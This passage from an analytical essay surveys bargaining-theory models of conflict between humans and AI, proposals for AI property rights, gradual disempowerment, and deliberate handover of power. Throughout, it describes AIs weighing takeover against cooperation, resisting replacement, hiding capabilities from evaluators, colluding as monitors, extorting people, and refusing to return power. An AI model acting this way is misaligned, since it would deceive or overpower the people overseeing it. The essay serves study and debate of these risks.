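|---|---|---|
| What fighting is worth to the AI | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| What fighting is worth to humans | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| The most humans can get in a deal | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Humans can later expect at most 0.15, less than the 0.2 they can expect from fighting now. If only the lasting division counts, they should attack at once. But both sides would prefer a permanent split of 0.7 for the AI and 0.3 for humans to fighting now. The AI would promise this today, but once its chance of winning reached 0.95, breaking the promise would be worth 0.85 to it, more than the 0.7 it would get by keeping it, and humans know that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if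 neither side is mistaken about anything.

The example depends on a large and fairly sudden change. With these costs, humans do better to fight now only if the AI's chance of winning will rise above 0.9, because at 0.85 they could still get up to 0.25. If the years before the change make up more than about 6 per cent of what is at stake, the AI could also avoid war by letting people have everything until then. Goldstein cites Fearon's similar finding that rational opponents may be able to avoid war by bargaining as power shifts gradually.

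He doesn't expect the shift to be gradual with AI, because AI abilities grow with data and computing power, some appear abruptly, and AIs increasingly help build better AIs. States have attacked over smaller shifts in power, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A rising power can also foresee such an attack and strike first.

Some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would leave an AI weaker, as letting an AI improve itself would people, so neither side can easily concede. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power. He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. That would address the problem directly, but companies and rival governments would first have to solve a commitment problem among themselves.

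### When both sides expect to win

War is also more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. A reader of Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gave the example of an AI that puts its chances of winning at 99 per cent and humans who put theirs at 50. With the costs used above, the AI would demand at least 0.89 of the total and humans at least 0.3, which add up to more than the whole. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 130 per cent, and here they add up to 149.

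Goldstein gives many reasons why each side's odds of winning would be hard to judge. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, nobody has fought a war between humans and AI before, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to machines. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a war, because both sides might be equally unsure and settle on the same odds. But AIs and people may interpret evidence very differently, and some leaders may assume that AI will always be docile and rate their own chance of victory at 100%. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

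Another participant in the discussion of Dung's paper replied that people are already irrational, but the vast majority aren't in a war zone at any given time. It is not obvious why a more rational opponent would make war more likely. This fairly answers the claim that human irrationality makes war likely, but states know a good deal about each other's armies from past wars, and people would have no such record for AI. In RAND's exercise, the players couldn't bargain with the rogue agents because they didn't know what the agents wanted and the agents never communicated.

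Even after a war starts, the two sides might limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they show restraint and 0.1 if they both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Human enemies have often limited their wars by settling on a line both recognise, such as a river, a border, or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons.

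Many of these lines may not exist between people and AI. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. But an AI with its own land could build factories that end its dependence on human workers, which would speed up the shift in power that he wants to slow.

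### Rights to own and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. They argue that current law puts humans and misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI today is a company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, which gives the AI a strong reason to resist.

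Invented payoffs show what trade could change.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs if trade is worth 5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 8 each |
| One attacks and the other doesn't | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. With trade, a side that expects peace does better to keep it, but a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two sides still have to trust each other, as in Goldstein's game about limiting a war.

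Salib and Goldstein consider simpler reforms and reject them. Threatening AIs with punishment won't deter them if they already expect their owners to switch them off. A right not to be shut down isn't credible, because people can't bind themselves to honour it as AIs grow more capable. A single contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because the side destroyed in a breach couldn't sue.

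They rely instead on billions of small deals, in which an AI might provide a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and together the deals give both sides a reason to keep the peace. The law already lets corporations, which also pursue their own goals, make contracts and own property. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it.

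Salib and Goldstein admit that this won't work for every AI. They write that the most powerful ones "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. In the table, if trade were worth only 0.5 to the AI, peace would give it 3.5 and a surprise attack 4, so the dilemma would return.

They think this point may come later than people expect because of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at both research and cleaning might still hire people to clean, because it could not spend those hours on research if it did the cleaning itself. It has this reason to hire people only while it is short of time or machines. Trade could also bring that point closer, because an AI could spend its earnings on robots that replace its human suppliers. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to become more powerful, but think this is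 less likely to make AIs dangerous than it might seem.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a situation in which people and an AI cannot bargain and a takeover always succeeds. In one example, the AI earns one unit per period, values each period 1 per cent less than the one before, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in every period. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to it, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the process, so it should take over unless it would lose more than about 49. But if people could reliably promise never to shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 units to it, slightly more than a takeover in which it lost nothing.

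### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who criticised the comparison between Pizarro and AI, thinks AIs will usually lose less by compromising than by going to war. In a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he wrote that an individual AI will probably never be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade.

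*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal. In the discussion below the post, Barnett describes an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals, it may be deactivated and make no more paperclips, so honest business is the better plan if it can own property. He cites Fearon's view that rational opponents fight because bargaining fails, not simply because their values differ.

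This argument is weaker for AIs that have nothing to fear from the police. Barnett answers that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's goals today, and a modern person would have a reason to oppose them only if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that an AI with property rights would still look for profitable ways to break whatever rules remained. He also pointed out that some of Fearon's "negotiated solutions" are what people normally call extortion. As the AIs had less to lose from war, they would offer people worse deals. Eventually they might offer a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still count as better than war for both sides.

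Barnett answered that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He expects people could still get something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged he hadn't fully defended this.

Barnett is probably right about AIs of roughly human strength, for which war would be a serious gamble. For much stronger ones, Byrnes's grim sequence follows from the bargaining model, because the least an AI will accept rises as its chance of winning approaches 1 and its expected losses from war approach 0. The example of the hunter-gatherers isn't very reassuring either, since many lost their land to farmers who wanted it but had no particular quarrel with them. Barnett doubts that AIs would treat people this way, partly because people can negotiate and might enhance themselves to keep up. His claim about extortion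 matters more, because it compares the deal with life before AI rather than with war.

### How much the AI must leave

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests that comparison with a simple mathematical model. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and an AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands, and AI raises it. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To do as well afterwards, they need sx to equal 1, which means a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need 10 per cent of them.

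How much an AI will give humans in a bargain depends on its independence, the fraction of its maximum output it could produce without them. An AI with an independence of 0.7 could take everything and still produce 70 per cent of its maximum. With human help it would produce the full amount, but it would have to leave people a share. If it doesn't care about them, it will therefore agree to give them less than 30 per cent.

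People need 10 per cent, so trade alone can leave both sides better off only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. This assumes that sustaining human labour and institutions takes less than 10 per cent of resources. If it takes 20 per cent, the limit falls to 0.8. The AI's overall capability doesn't change the limit, because an AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help but can also produce a thousand times as much without it.

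At full independence, people contribute nothing, and anything they keep is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. They can then keep their 10 per cent only if they could destroy more than 10 per cent of the AI's output when talks fail. The two kinds of leverage add up, so at an independence of 0.95, where human help is worth 5 per cent to the AI, a threat to destroy a little over 5 per cent would be enough. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship as mutualism if it rests entirely on threats, because the AI would be better off without people.

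### Accepted, peaceful and worse than before

Even below the limit of 0.9, people may not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed. For humans, this can be much worse than life before AI, because they might lose land or energy, or be defeated in a war.

Suppose that resources are ten times as productive as before, that 5 per cent of them is enough to sustain the labour the AI needs, and that failed talks would halve people's pre-AI payoff, from 0.63 to 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer people 5 per cent of the resources. That gives them a payoff of about 0.39, which they accept because it is better than 0.32. Without a war, people end up with the equivalent of half the resources they had before AI. This could happen even if the AI depended completely on human labour, since it has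 to give people only enough to keep them working.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In about 62 per cent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining with an AI that didn't care about humans led to such a division in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts, but they show that being useful to an AI is often not enough to get a good deal from it.

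Whether such a bargain is a defeat depends partly on why refusing it would have been so bad. In the model, people accept less than they had before AI only if refusing would also leave them worse off than before. If refusing would leave them worse off because the AI threatened to wreck their power grids, the bargain is extortion, and it seems right to call it a defeat even though both sides agreed to it. If AIs have outbid people for land and energy, nobody has threatened anyone, and "defeat" fits less well. Greenblatt's exception for honoured trades makes more sense in the second case than in the first.

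Being worse off is also different from losing power. With a 15 per cent share of resources that are ten times as productive, people would have one and a half times what they had before AI. But the AI would hold the other 85 per cent, and people might have no say in how it was used. They would then be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, though better off than before. Conversely, a country that pays heavy tribute is poorer, but it hasn't lost for good if it keeps an army that could end the payments next year.

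Mohseni partly accounts for power by considering people who value both what they consume and their ability to correct the AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, even one with modest goals, would let them keep that ability only if it cared about them somewhat.

### Does the AI always want more?

Once trade and threats fail, people can stay above their old level only if the AI cares about them enough. Mohseni measures this care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff compared with its own goal. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need 10 per cent of the resources. If all the resources are worth 10 to the AI's goal, the weight must be above 0.61. If they are worth 1,000, it must be above 0.99. The figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI finds more uses for resources.

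This depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which could be false. An AI might want something limited, or the share people need might shrink as fast as the AI's demands grow.

| How productive AI makes resources | Share people need | Trade can work while independence is below | Damage people must be able to do at full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 50% | 0.5 | More than 50% of output |
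| 10 times | 10% | 0.9 | More than 10% |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.99 | More than 1% |

The table assumes that sustaining human labour never takes more than the share people need. The bottom row is close to the world Barnett expects, in which satisfying people takes so few resources that even weak leverage or mild concern is enough. If resources became 1,000 times as productive for people while their value to the AI rose to 1,000, the required weight would fall back to 0.61. Mohseni accepts the logic but replies that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

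Another weakness is the assumption that the total resources are fixed. If an AI drew most of its resources from space, people could keep everything they had before AI, which was little more than the Earth, and this would be a tiny share of the new total. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with insatiable goals would want the Earth as well, so the outcome again depends on whether it would give up a tiny fraction of its resources to spare people, which Yudkowsky and Greenblatt dispute.

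### One AI or many

Goldstein, Salib and Mohseni mostly treat AI as a single party. If several AIs compete for human help, they will offer more for it, but never more than it is worth. At an independence of 0.95, the help is worth 5 per cent, however many AIs compete.

Competition can also favour the least generous AIs. Suppose some AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources and others leave nothing, and AIs grow in proportion to what they keep. According to Mohseni, the selfish AIs will spread unless they expect to lose at least 10 per cent in penalties. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent and the generous AIs survive. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, and the selfish ones never report each other, this protection fails once more than a third of the AIs are selfish. The result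 assumes that AIs which keep more resources multiply faster. Developers might prevent that by retiring selfish models, which Mohseni counts as a penalty, but they would have to keep doing so.

Humans aren't a single party either. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, it can play them off against each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

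In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's supplies. Even if the AI gives the elite's welfare no weight, the elite stays better off than before until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a weight of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI's independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict, which seems realistic but isn't inevitable. A bargain could therefore be excellent for humanity on average and still leave most people worse off.

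### Must human leverage fall?

Mohseni explicitly assumes that people's leverage declines as AI becomes more capable. AI could plausibly come to depend less on people, since companies are trying to build AI that can do all human work. But Steckler's evidence on military procurement suggests that replacing physical equipment could take a long time.

The decline in people's ability to do damage is less certain. Mohseni reasons that if this ability grows more slowly than the AI's output, it will become relatively small. Destroying 20 units of output removes a fifth of 100 but only a fiftieth of 1,000. But some threats grow with their target, such as cutting the power to an AI's data centres, which would remove a proportion of its output however large that output was. Such a threat weakens when the AI disperses or protects its equipment, not simply when it becomes more productive. The AI also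 has to believe that people would carry out the threat, and Vermeer's survey of last resorts shows how badly some of these measures would hurt the people using them.

If people's leverage does fall, they need to use it in time, and Mohseni finds obstacles to doing so. Even an AI that is well disposed towards people has a reason to hide its abilities if it expects them to stop its development once they learn how capable it is. Evaluations could then fail when people most need them, and a hidden ability wouldn't prove that the AI had bad intentions.

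The other obstacle is that a fairly kind AI can make a breakdown more likely. Mohseni gives an example where people can halt AI development before the AI becomes more powerful. If the AI doesn't care about people, they halt development in 65 per cent of the cases considered, leaving both sides worse off. If the AI gives people a weight of 0.8, this rises to 86 per cent, because the AI treats them so well at first that they have more to lose later. The problem disappears only when the AI's care is almost perfect.

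A binding promise would also solve the problem, so Mohseni recommends developing ways to commit AIs to future terms while people can still halt the transition. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, courts could enforce such terms for a while. But once an AI no longer feared human courts, something else would have to make it keep the terms. That would be either another AI, which would need its own reason to protect people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.

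## Gradual disempowerment: loss of influence without a rebellion

The bargaining models assume two sides that know they are dealing with each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without an opposing side, even if no AI disobeys, deceives anyone or wants power. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over people because it does the job better or more cheaply, and eventually people have very little say in what happens to the world.

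### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures give most people at least some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues trace this to two kinds of control. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its output for over a century, so the economy is mostly a way for people to make things for each other. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police. That dependence has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Customs and ideologies depend on people to pass them on, so the most destructive ones have tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them.

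People can easily overlook how much they benefit from institutions needing them, because institutions always have. If AI can do the work and the thinking, an employer or an army has less reason to keep people content. People's deliberate control over institutions also weakens, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs. AI may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A media company that profits from addictive content, for example, would get better at making it.

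Competition makes it hard for companies and countries to avoid handing work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on human review of every decision will probably lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes human workers even less competitive.

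### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. If it governs so badly that a tenth of them emigrate, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. AI then takes over most jobs. Twenty years later the government raises $300 billion, of which workers provide $30 billion and AI companies $270 billion. Losing a tenth of the workers now reduces revenue by 1 per cent, while losing a tenth of the companies' payments reduces it by 9 per cent. The finance minister therefore has much more reason to listen to the companies than to the workers, even though nobody has changed the constitution.

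Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The government in the example could use its new wealth to pay everyone a generous income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then need the government's money more than it needed theirs. They would be relying on the state to correct the economy just as the state was losing its own reasons to serve them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

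People could lose influence over culture in the same way. Suppose AI now produces most of the country's news and entertainment, and a new party proposes to limit automation. The companies warn that they will move abroad. The treasury calculates how much everyone's monthly payment would fall, and voters ask their AI assistants, which honestly confirm the figure. The party loses. By the next election, the companies are richer and fewer voters remember doing a job that others needed done.

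Oil states support the mechanism, but there are exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. However, Norwegians still did most of the country's work and staffed its police, so the case doesn't show what happens when a state needs its citizens for almost nothing. Pensioners are a better counterexample, since governments look after them long after they stop working. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and their children pay taxes. It is hard to find a historical case of a state that served its whole population well when it could have done without them.

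### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two views of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. As an example, she cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which people usually treat as social problems rather than threats to human survival.

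Decisive and accumulative catastrophes are irreversible for different reasons. After a decisive one, either nobody is left to recover or a victor prevents the survivors from trying. After an accumulative one, people can't recover even if nobody stops them, because the institutions they would use have already failed. A country normally gets through a banking crisis with the help of working courts, a press that people believe and a government that can borrow. If all of these have become fragile, a fairly modest shock can spread from one to the next.

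Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario still ends in a visible collapse, but the collapse is a poor marker of when humanity was defeated. The same shock might have done little harm ten years earlier, and if it hadn't come, another probably would have. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a collapse, and the economy could grow quickly throughout. It therefore doesn't meet Ord's test for an existential catastrophe, though Kulveit and colleagues call it one. Their usage seems better to me, because the seriousness of a permanent loss shouldn't depend on how fast it happened.

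A gradual loss also has no equivalent of the siege of Cusco. People may try many times to reverse it, but each attempt looks like ordinary politics, such as a bill that doesn't pass or a party that loses an election.

### Elections that no longer decide anything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than ever while AI makes more and more of the decisions. They still own houses and shares and elect politicians, but the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations that no human understands. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, similarly fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance,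 politics or science any more.

One way to test whether an election still matters is to ask what would have changed if the other side had won. If the budget, police powers and number of data centres would have been the same, voters no longer control them, even if the count was honest. Some elections today already fail this test, so a stricter one is whether a large and determined majority could still force a change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human influence from 0 to 1 and distinguishes its present level from the chance that its loss is permanent, so a country could have a low score now and still recover. The score depends on which decisions one thinks people ought to control, and it doesn't show how influence is divided among people.

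In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, so that a family whose income had doubled could still go hungry if the price of food had risen fivefold, even if entertainment were almost free. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction stories. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that kills everyone, and placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. This is one researcher's judgement, and extinction would require much more than a loss of influence.

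Neither version has a clear winner. The AI systems may not want to rule, and newer models keep replacing them. Executives keep their titles but follow AI advice because their competitors do. Shareholders come closest to winning, at least for a while. But Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

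An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that organisations end up hastening the machine future and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. If that is right, the process could continue without benefiting any of its participants. Asimov's Machines had a purpose, and Byerley could ask somebody what it was, but here there might be nobody to negotiate with or overthrow.

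### Measuring the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements for each domain, but people could miss the loss even while watching them.

| Domain | What people have supplied | Proposed measurements | How people could miss the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and spending | Shares of output going to workers and to AI; how many major company decisions AI makes | Wages may rise for a time before they collapse |
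| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Services may improve and crime may fall |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | How much popular content people make; how common and deep relationships with AI are | Human art may flourish while its influence shrinks |

The point about wages comes from a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. In the model, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. As a cultural example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties between tribes than before, yet have little influence in the states where they live.

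*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines loss of influence in individual, real-world conversations with chatbots. It assesses whether an exchange leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, judgements that don't reflect their own values, or actions that don't fit those values. Deferring to a chatbot doesn't by itself count as a loss of influence, since someone who follows sound medical advice may be better able to do what they want. These individual losses could contribute to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects values that people working alone wouldn't have expressed.

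This is useful evidence about one route to disempowerment, but it measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person could think entirely for herself while using chatbots and still live under a government that no longer needs her taxes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within the armed forces, and warns that people might not notice the decline until they have given up their authority.

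In *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), The Harvard Crimson reports on an October lecture at Harvard by Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said many in the industry believe that AI will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. If someone who held that belief five or ten years ago had heard what today's AI can do, Ball said, they would have predicted much higher unemployment and much more disempowerment than we see.

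That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected human influence to shrink as fast as AI's abilities grew. It is weaker evidence about how the process ends, because institutions may adopt AI slowly and then quickly, and job losses may be a late sign. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, society may have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

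### Advisers who could warn people

If everyone had an AI adviser that was wiser than any human and on their side, it would presumably warn them that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among the measures worth developing, but they argue that making each AI follow its designers' intentions isn't enough. A manager whose adviser explains how automation will disempower humanity may still have to automate, because competitors will. The company's AI serves the company, so it could be loyal and still help replace people.

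This answer works well against advisers that only provide information, but less well against those that can also negotiate. Companies and states often fail to restrain themselves because they can't check each other's promises, and AI delegates might be much better at designing agreements that both sides can verify. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems to require AI that can replace people at nearly everything but can't help them solve a coordination problem that everyone can see. That could well be true for a few years, which might be long enough for people to lose the power to enforce an agreement.

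*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser as its influence over them grows. It uses the person's original goals to compare how well they could have done without an adviser and how well they can expect to do after relying on one. Under the model's assumptions, the person can secure less through their own choices as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change.

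Suppose someone could achieve 70 out of 100 of her goals alone and achieves 90 with a benevolent adviser. She is better off, but if years of reliance have reduced what she could achieve alone to 40, she depends on the adviser for the other 50. Whether this is a bad trade depends on the adviser staying benevolent and available. Most people accept similar trades with doctors and electricians, but they can usually find another one if they need to.

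### Losing ground without becoming poorer

Matthew Barnett has compared humanity's prospects to those of an aristocracy, which can lose its relative standing and still become better off. A duke's descendants may have no seat in parliament and a much smaller share of the country's wealth than he did, but they have antibiotics and central heating. On this view, people should care about how well they live rather than what fraction of the world they control.

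Millidge uses the same history to show that an established class can't keep its power by owning property. The two points are compatible, because the English aristocracy lost power and most of its members still lived comfortably afterwards. The lesson depends on which aristocracy one picks, though, since revolutionaries in France and Russia killed many nobles and took their land.

A more important difference is that the aristocrats' successors were human. Factory owners and their workers wanted clean water, medicine and warm houses, so an economy that served them also produced what the aristocrats needed. An economy that mostly served AI would produce chips and electricity, and people would get only what they could still pay for. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losing the ability to direct resources is an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall. Someone who cares only about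 comfort may disagree, but even they have reason to worry about whether it will last once nobody needs to provide it.

### AIs as lawful citizens

Suppose a country holds a free and well-informed referendum and recognises AIs as persons, with the legal rights that Barnett expects them to seek. The AIs keep every contract and pay their taxes. Later they gain the right to vote, because many people think it unfair to tax them without representation. If there are a million AI voters and their number doubles every year, they will outnumber all the people on Earth in about thirteen years. They then elect a government of AIs, which respects human property and holds elections on time.

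People have lost control of the government, but nobody has broken a law or defied a developer. This wouldn't be a takeover under Greenblatt's definition, though it would be under broader ones. If a takeover has to happen against human wishes, whether this is one depends on whose wishes count, since the people who voted in the referendum may have wanted it and their grandchildren may not.

Giving up power to AIs would differ from the usual handover between generations, which isn't considered a takeover even though the old can't control the young. Children need the same food, air and hospitals as their grandparents, so a government that serves the young usually does something for the old as well. AI citizens would have different needs. They could also increase their numbers by copying themselves, and electoral laws weren't written to handle that.

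The example suggests keeping "takeover" for cases in which AIs gain power by force, fraud or disobedience, or in which people had no real chance to refuse. Disempowerment describes the outcome for people, which can follow from a lawful process. A country that wanted to avoid disempowerment could recognise AIs' right to own property or not to suffer mistreatment without giving every copy a vote.

### Handing over power on purpose

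Some people in the industry expect humanity to give up control deliberately. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes talking to a man who builds AI at a large company and thought humanity would be permanently disempowered under an AI ruler, hopefully a benevolent one. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regard such a "handover" as one of the better futures. Some would even accept human extinction if something better replaced us, though Teslo doesn't think this view is common.

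Nobody has good figures on how many people in AI companies favour handing control to AI. Williams (2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*) cites Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, with a higher share inside the companies, but this is an impression, not a survey result. Mills (2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

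Amodei rejected the idea the same day. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Williams doesn't believe him, while Mowshowitz finds the rejection consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

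The distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough for driving, but much less so for drafting a law, forecasting its effects and advising a minister on whether to sign it. Each of these is a task, yet a government that automated all of them would have handed over much of its power without ever deciding to. A deliberate handover would happen at a known time, so people could debate it beforehand and set terms.

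If everyone understood those terms and freely agreed to them, "succession" would be a better word than "defeat". A handover today would fall far short of that kind of agreement. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. If a few companies went ahead with a handover anyway, everyone else would lose power against their wishes, even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended.

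Consent also means less if nobody can withdraw it. A parent who gives a daughter power of attorney can normally cancel it while still of sound mind. An AI that would return control whenever people asked would leave them with the final say, so they would arguably not have lost power at all. But some supporters want a different kind of AI. Forethought has published an argument that, if people do hand over to AI, they should choose AIs that reflect carefully on ethics and do what they conclude is best, even where this differs greatly from current practice. This is meant to avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. Such an AI might refuse to give power back if it concluded that people would misuse it, and the people who agreed to the handover couldn't have known what it would conclude.

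Mowshowitz doesn't like handover either, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is worse or would soon fall apart. If he is right, people who build it would be choosing between a handover and something worse, and their agreement would be closer to the extorted bargains than to a free gift. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose keeping other choices open by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to stay in control, with trustworthy AIs watching over the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.
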